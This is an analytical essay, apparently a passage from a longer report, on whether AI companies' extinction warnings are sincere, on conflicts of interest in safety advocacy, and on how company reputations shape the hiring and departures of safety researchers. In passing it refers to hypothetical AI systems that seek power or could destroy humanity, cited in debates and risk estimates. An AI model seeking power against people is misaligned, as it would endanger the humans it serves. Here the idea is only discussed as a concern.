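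The survey also doesn't show that outsiders are just as worried as insiders. Its designers think it under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies have been publishing less in the venues they sampled from. They would need many more answers from company employees to compare the groups.

Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio began warning the public in 2023, while LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had only just left Google, but by leaving he gave up a reason to promote its products. Kokotajlo made a clearer sacrifice when he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, since refusing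 could have cost him $2 million in shares.

#### What the leaders said before

Alexander's second point is best documented for Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in technology, he took part in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. The transcript is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

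This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell Claude, his company's AI model. It is weaker evidence of why he supports particular policies now. He writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind in 2026, when a slowdown might also have suited his company, which was near the front of the field. His long-held belief and his company's interests therefore both give him reason to support a slowdown, and his early record can't show which mattered more.

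People also doubt AI company leaders because they keep building what they say they fear. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists the companies' reasons: AI has benefits, they need a dangerous system to learn how to make it safe, and they believe someone worse would build it otherwise. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, rejects the last reason. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

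#### Whether it would be a foolish plot

AI's unpopularity supports Alexander's third point. Telling customers that a product might kill them is probably a bad way to sell more of it. But warnings that turn the public against AI in general may still benefit Anthropic if they convince banks and hospitals that it is the careful supplier. Executives also adopt foolish strategies quite often, so showing that this one is foolish doesn't show that nobody tried it.

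The charge of regulatory capture can hold even if the companies sincerely believe their warnings. A locksmith who has worried about burglary since he was a teenager might honestly believe it is rising, and the police and several criminologists might agree. He might then ask the town council to require a type of lock that only his shop and one other can supply. Even if everything he says about burglars is true, the council should still ask whether a cheaper lock would do.

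Amodei is fairly open about Anthropic gaining from safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better when the careful company is also the leading one. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. If his theory is right, the company is meant to benefit from being seen as careful, so evidence that safety is good for business does not by itself show that the safety is fake.

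Alexander's reply therefore counts against the claim that the companies made up the danger, but not against von Thun's claim that they have a conflict of interest. To judge von Thun's claim, legislators have to look at who must comply with each proposal, who picks the auditors, and whether a smaller developer could afford to comply.

### Money for candidates

AI companies and their leaders have funded opposite sides of the political fight over AI rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund Leading the Future, a political group that supports industry-friendly candidates and opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

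Brockman's preference dates back to at least 2017. Alexander cites a New Yorker account of OpenAI that year, when an adviser proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and win. Brockman's politics are not necessarily OpenAI's, but voters may find it hard to reconcile the company's call for mandatory national rules with its president's support for a group that fights strict ones.

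If the whole industry were using fear to obtain regulation, its leaders would presumably fund the same side. Their split shows that they disagree about whether regulation would help them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to all of them, has told Trump that there is too much alarm about AI. But the split doesn't show that Anthropic is sincere, since a company that expected to profit from safety rules could have made the same $20 million donation. It would be more revealing if Public First Action backed a bill that Anthropic opposed, such as a ban on training larger models.

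### The cost to independent advocates

Suspicion of AI companies also hurts safety groups that take no money from them. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* distinguishes a camp of true believers, who would halt AI if they could, from a corporate camp led by Anthropic. It accepts that most people in the field are sincere, but claims that both camps want the same small circle to control the technology. By this reasoning, protesters who march on Anthropic's office are Anthropic's allies. Hot Air goes further and calls the AI safety industry a creation of Amodei and his associates, although MIRI was working on AI's dangers long before Anthropic existed. People believe the accusation partly because safety advocates do have friends at the companies and share donors with them.

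Independent advocates therefore have trouble supporting a good bill once a company has endorsed it. Opponents can describe them as the company's lobbyists if they join in, but without them the bill loses the supporters who have nothing to gain from it. Verasight's poll suggests that many voters already suspect companies of proposing rules that serve themselves.

Even ordinary help for a whistleblower can make the whistleblowing look staged. Kokotajlo said he had counselled Coxon before the resignation. Kinzinger, a former congressman, does not claim that anyone staged the events of September, but he finds it convenient that the public became afraid and, within days, three rival executives agreed on a solution. He still takes the danger seriously and thinks readers are right to be uneasy. Readers like him might trust an advocate who warned about AI and opposed the companies' preferred rules,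 if they could tell the advocate apart from the companies.

### Disclosure and independent funding

One remedy is for people who warn about AI to disclose who pays them, whether they own shares in an AI company, and who funds their organisation. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did something similar in interviews that Palisade Research filmed with current and former company staff. When marketing came up, she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, SMARTmania reports. Palisade also admitted that its speakers were not representative. It had found them through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number worked on safety.

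Some people in the movement also want officials to treat policy work by company staff as corporate lobbying, as they would in other industries. Officials could then read a memo from Anthropic's policy team as they would one from an oil company, knowing that it may be well informed but that the company has a stake in the policy. This kind of disclosure is easy, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and it does little about people whose ties to the companies are friendships or hopes of a future job.

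Independent funding would deal with more of the problem but is harder to arrange, because several of the field's biggest donors have financial ties to OpenAI or Anthropic. An advocacy group can refuse money from donors with such ties, but it would then have to raise its budget from small donors or from foundations with no stake in AI, and compete for staff with organisations that accept the money.

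The government could charge every large developer a fee and use the money to pay evaluators assigned by a public agency. A company could not then choose a lenient evaluator or stop paying a strict one. The agency would need protection from politicians as well as companies, because a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could appoint people who would not look for it.

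## How the companies' image affects the recruitment of safety researchers

Some of the people who hear advocates praise or condemn AI companies are deciding where to work. A company known for taking safety seriously may attract researchers who worry about AI. If campaigners call all work at AI companies complicit, some of these researchers may stay away or resign, and less cautious people may take their places. Hostility may also make capabilities researchers less willing to listen to anyone who talks about safety. These effects are plausible, but most of the evidence is anecdotal, because the companies hold the most useful data, on who turns down their job offers and why.

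### Hiring on a reputation for safety

Dario Amodei and others think that careful conduct helps a company recruit. An OpenAI investor quoted in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) said that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Such people are so scarce that a few got pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will decide that they work for the bad guys, because this would make hiring and retention harder. Neither the investor nor Wiblin gives figures.

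The companies' actions are slightly better evidence. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, which some of OpenAI's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. But Curi adds that executives were also adapting to a political backlash, so it is hard to say how much the fear of losing staff mattered.

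Worried researchers seem to have gathered at Anthropic. Seven OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety, and its staff were far more likely to sign "Pacing the Frontier" than those at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement himself, which must have made it easier for his employees to sign.

A company's reputation for safety can also attract people who end up doing work other than safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), some companies have suggested that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. If this is common, advocates who praise a company's safety work may be helping it staff its capabilities teams.

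### How career advice changed

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has become more wary of AI companies. In June 2023, its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" at these companies had a high potential to reduce risks from AI, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as another advantage. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours changed "many roles" to "some roles" and wrote that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Koehler (2024) explained in a forum post that events in the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs.

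Most of the events that 80,000 Hours describes happened at OpenAI. The board fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty but lost the struggle that followed. Senior safety researchers resigned, reportedly because the company had not given them computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI had also financially pressured departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The company's conduct therefore seems to have changed 80,000 Hours' advice more than any campaigner's description of the company did. This is the best-documented case of a company's image affecting what potential recruits hear, but nobody has measured how many of them took a different job as a result.

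80,000 Hours currently describes its recommendation on working at AI companies as "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of policy work. It advises against most others, including marketing, fundraising and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that working in communications there is not. It warns applicants that current employees give a biased picture because companies select people who believe in their decisions. It also warns of "golden handcuffs", pay so high that people stay longer than they think they should.

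80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that it doesn't matter who takes a harmful job because someone else would do it anyway. It says high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talented people. It also quotes an anonymous adviser who notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by only 1/6,000. But this calculation assumes that all researchers contribute equally, and the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies pay for some of them suggest that they don't.

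Critics of this advice think that nobody should do work that speeds up AI while there is no plan to make it safe. 80,000 Hours also discloses a possible conflict of interest. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Readers have some reason to be careful with what 80,000 Hours writes about Anthropic, though its criticism of the company has hardly softened. Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, called a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated "really wrong-headed" because the bill would make it very hard to halt a dangerous training run. He asked Anthropic's employees to object, and the company has said it will rewrite part of the draft.

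Wiblin wants employees to complain loudly and sometimes quit publicly. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of the leading companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". A graduate who follows 80,000 Hours' advice today could therefore take a safety job at a company and expect to help pressure it. This approach is closer to what Pamela Mishkin's coalition offers than to the September marchers' call to walk out.

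### What people said when they resigned

Understanding AI reports that William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. He had also helped write that year's open letter on the right to warn, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence* (2024). When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety, in February 2026, he wrote that he felt unable to act with enough integrity there. His complaint is closer than Saunders's to the protesters' charge of complicity, because it concerned his own part in the company's work.

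Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google on 25 September 2026. He worked on chip-design tools, not safety research, in a Google DeepMind team that wanted to make AI much faster and cheaper. Financial Express' *Want future work to be pro-human* reports that he found it "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that would not speed up AI. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) reports that he had considered trying to influence events from inside Google DeepMind, but the effect did not seem significant. He expected leaving to have very little effect too, but more than none, because some of his skills were rare.

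O'Callahan resigned 17 days after Jacob Coxon, but he told his colleagues that his decision had nothing to do with the recent resignations. He had had the date in mind for a while because he was going on a backpacking trip with friends. Ten months before he left, O'Callahan (2025) wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity. At the time, he was visiting Google DeepMind's offices around the world and talking to people there about mass unemployment and extinction. Evidently someone can hold this belief and stay in the job for months, so advocates who convince an employee of the danger will not necessarily persuade the employee to leave.

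In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner objects that the company sold AI to the military without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for the evaluation group METR and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*. His former colleague Bilal Chughtai planned to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind lost two worried researchers when Engels and Chughtai left, but both stayed in the safety field.

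Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. SMARTmania reports that he told Palisade Research he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. To persuade him to leave, a critic would probably have to show that his research doesn't help, since he could agree that his employer is reckless and still think his own work useful.

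### Who remains when worried staff leave

Departures could make a company less careful even if the size of its safety team stays the same. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers, of whom 20 would object publicly if managers rushed out a dangerous model. A campaign persuades 8 of those 20 to leave. The company replaces them with applicants who weren't bothered by the campaign, only 1 of whom would object. The team still has 50 members and may publish just as many papers, but only 13 would now object. The loss could still be worth it if the 8 who left achieved more at an independent evaluator than they would have by staying.

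The closest real case is OpenAI in the spring of 2024, when the company dissolved its team working on the control of future, much more capable systems after several senior members resigned. The resignations may have made it easier for OpenAI to close the team, or the company may already have lost interest in the work, which is roughly what the researchers said when they left. Lack of support drove them out, and there is no sign that campaigners shamed them into leaving.

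Something similar may have begun at Anthropic. Joe Benton was one of the safety researchers there who publicly confirmed Coxon's account in September, and by the end of that month Financial Express had listed him among people who had recently left AI companies over safety. A single departure doesn't establish a trend, though, and Evan Hubinger had supported Coxon at least as bluntly.

### Whether employees can speak freely

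Researchers may be more willing to join a company if they can criticise it once they are there. Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and SMARTmania reports that it had published 12 of them. Palisade admits that the speakers are not representative of all staff. The only speaker from Anthropic was Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he left Anthropic in 2022, so the series includes no one who has worked there in the past four years.

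Mowshowitz thinks interviews like these usually feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing extinction. He mostly blames cultural pressure, but also a lack of permission in some cases, especially at Anthropic. He adds that companies using frightening warnings to advertise their products would not restrict the employees who give them. That is a fair point, though a company might want such warnings to come only from its chief executive.

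Several Anthropic researchers endorsed Coxon's warning under their own names, which seems inconsistent with the claim that the company keeps its staff quiet. Both could be true if employees can post freely on X but need approval for a filmed interview. The most sought-after researchers may also be able to say things that others can't. Curi reports that "largely freewheeling policies" let them share their views on the AI race on X, and that their scarcity gives them great leverage over their employers.

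Events at OpenAI that autumn suggested that this freedom had limits. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so. On 1 October, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting about AI safety in the weeks before.

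OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It adds that the three deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust more serious than anything in the researchers' public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said what the breach was, so outsiders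 can't judge who is right.

The dismissals could discourage applicants and employees even if OpenAI is right. The three researchers said in their letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had already chilled open disagreement, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. A safety researcher who works with outside evaluators might now share less with them, or prefer to work for one. No figures on OpenAI's applications or resignations since October are public, so this is a guess.

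*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed by the Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted and 40% fear of losing shares in the company. The survey suggests that silence is common throughout the industry, but it doesn't show how often the concerns were about safety, because the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy". An employee who ignored an exaggerated sales claim counted the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous test result.

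Mousicos also reports that 72% of respondents would support a pause in AI capabilities, but only 2% to 10% of the staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the much milder "Pacing the Frontier" by its first evening. People may be bolder in a survey than under their own names, or the survey may have reached an unusual group. Many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. This is the most direct evidence that a company's honesty affects where people work, although it only covers what they say they would do.

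### Researchers who do not work on safety

Alexander feared in 2022 that the movement would lose the goodwill of ordinary AI researchers if it was hostile to the companies. The closest evidence from that period is a study of how researchers responded to safety advocates' writing, before most advocates had attacked the companies. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed short introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences, who rated how much they liked and agreed with each text.

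Gates reports that machine-learning researchers preferred technical texts written for them, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in the field, did well, while Joseph Carlsmith's report on the existential risk from AI systems that seek power did poorly. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, which discusses the results, expresses the hope of finding or writing texts that would persuade these researchers and also state the most pressing concerns directly, but the most popular texts evidently did not do both.

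This was a small pilot study. If half of 28 readers like a text, the share in the whole field could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. The texts also differed in author, length, style and argument, so it is unclear whether readers objected to the talk of extinction or to the philosophy. The study doesn't test Alexander's fear directly, because a researcher may find an essay too philosophical without feeling that its author is an enemy.

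Conversation may work better than reading. Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI and contacted them again five to six months later. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The study had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate a conversation's effect when the person they talked to asks about it. People who change their beliefs also don't necessarily change jobs, as O'Callahan's ten months at Google show. Still, these interviews suggest many capabilities researchers were willing to listen to someone who treated them as colleagues.

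In December 2024, a year and a half after protesters gathered outside Sam Altman's talk in London, most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey still wanted more work on AI safety. Early protests had therefore not turned most respondents against the subject, though researchers who resented it may have ignored the invitation. Campaigning has also become much more confrontational since the survey, which came before the hunger strikes, the firebomb at Altman's house and the marches that called on employees to quit. Researchers could learn more by repeating Gates and Burns's test with two versions of one technical text, one of which also accuses the companies of recklessness.

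### People missing from the evidence

Researchers who resign publicly are not typical of those who leave. They must be willing to face journalists and confident of finding other work, and they are probably more worried than colleagues who leave quietly. Saunders, Sharma and O'Callahan each wrote or spoke at length about their reasons, but someone who felt ashamed of the job and moved to a bank may have told nobody. Others leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Tech Brew cites reports that Google's researchers were frustrated because the company was selling computing power to rivals such as Anthropic instead of letting them use it. Counting all departures would mix such people with those who left over safety.

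People who never applied are even harder to find. No company's records show the student who sees a march outside Anthropic's office and chooses a doctorate in biology, or the one who takes up safety research because the marchers made the danger seem real. News stories could therefore mislead even if all of them are true, because a campaign might inspire ten widely reported resignations and also, without anyone noticing, deter or attract a hundred applicants.

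Training programmes for safety researchers could study how the companies' image affects applicants' choice of jobs. MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so it has contact with many people who are interested in safety research but haven't settled on an employer. After making admissions decisions, it could randomly show applicants different descriptions of the same company, for instance as a careful developer or as part of a reckless industry, then ask which jobs they would accept there and at independent organisations. Waiting until then would spare applicants any pressure to give the answer they thought MATS wanted. Two years later, it could ask all of them, including those it had rejected, where they worked and which offers they had refused. Reading one description would probably not change many careers, but the answers would at least include people who never joined a company.
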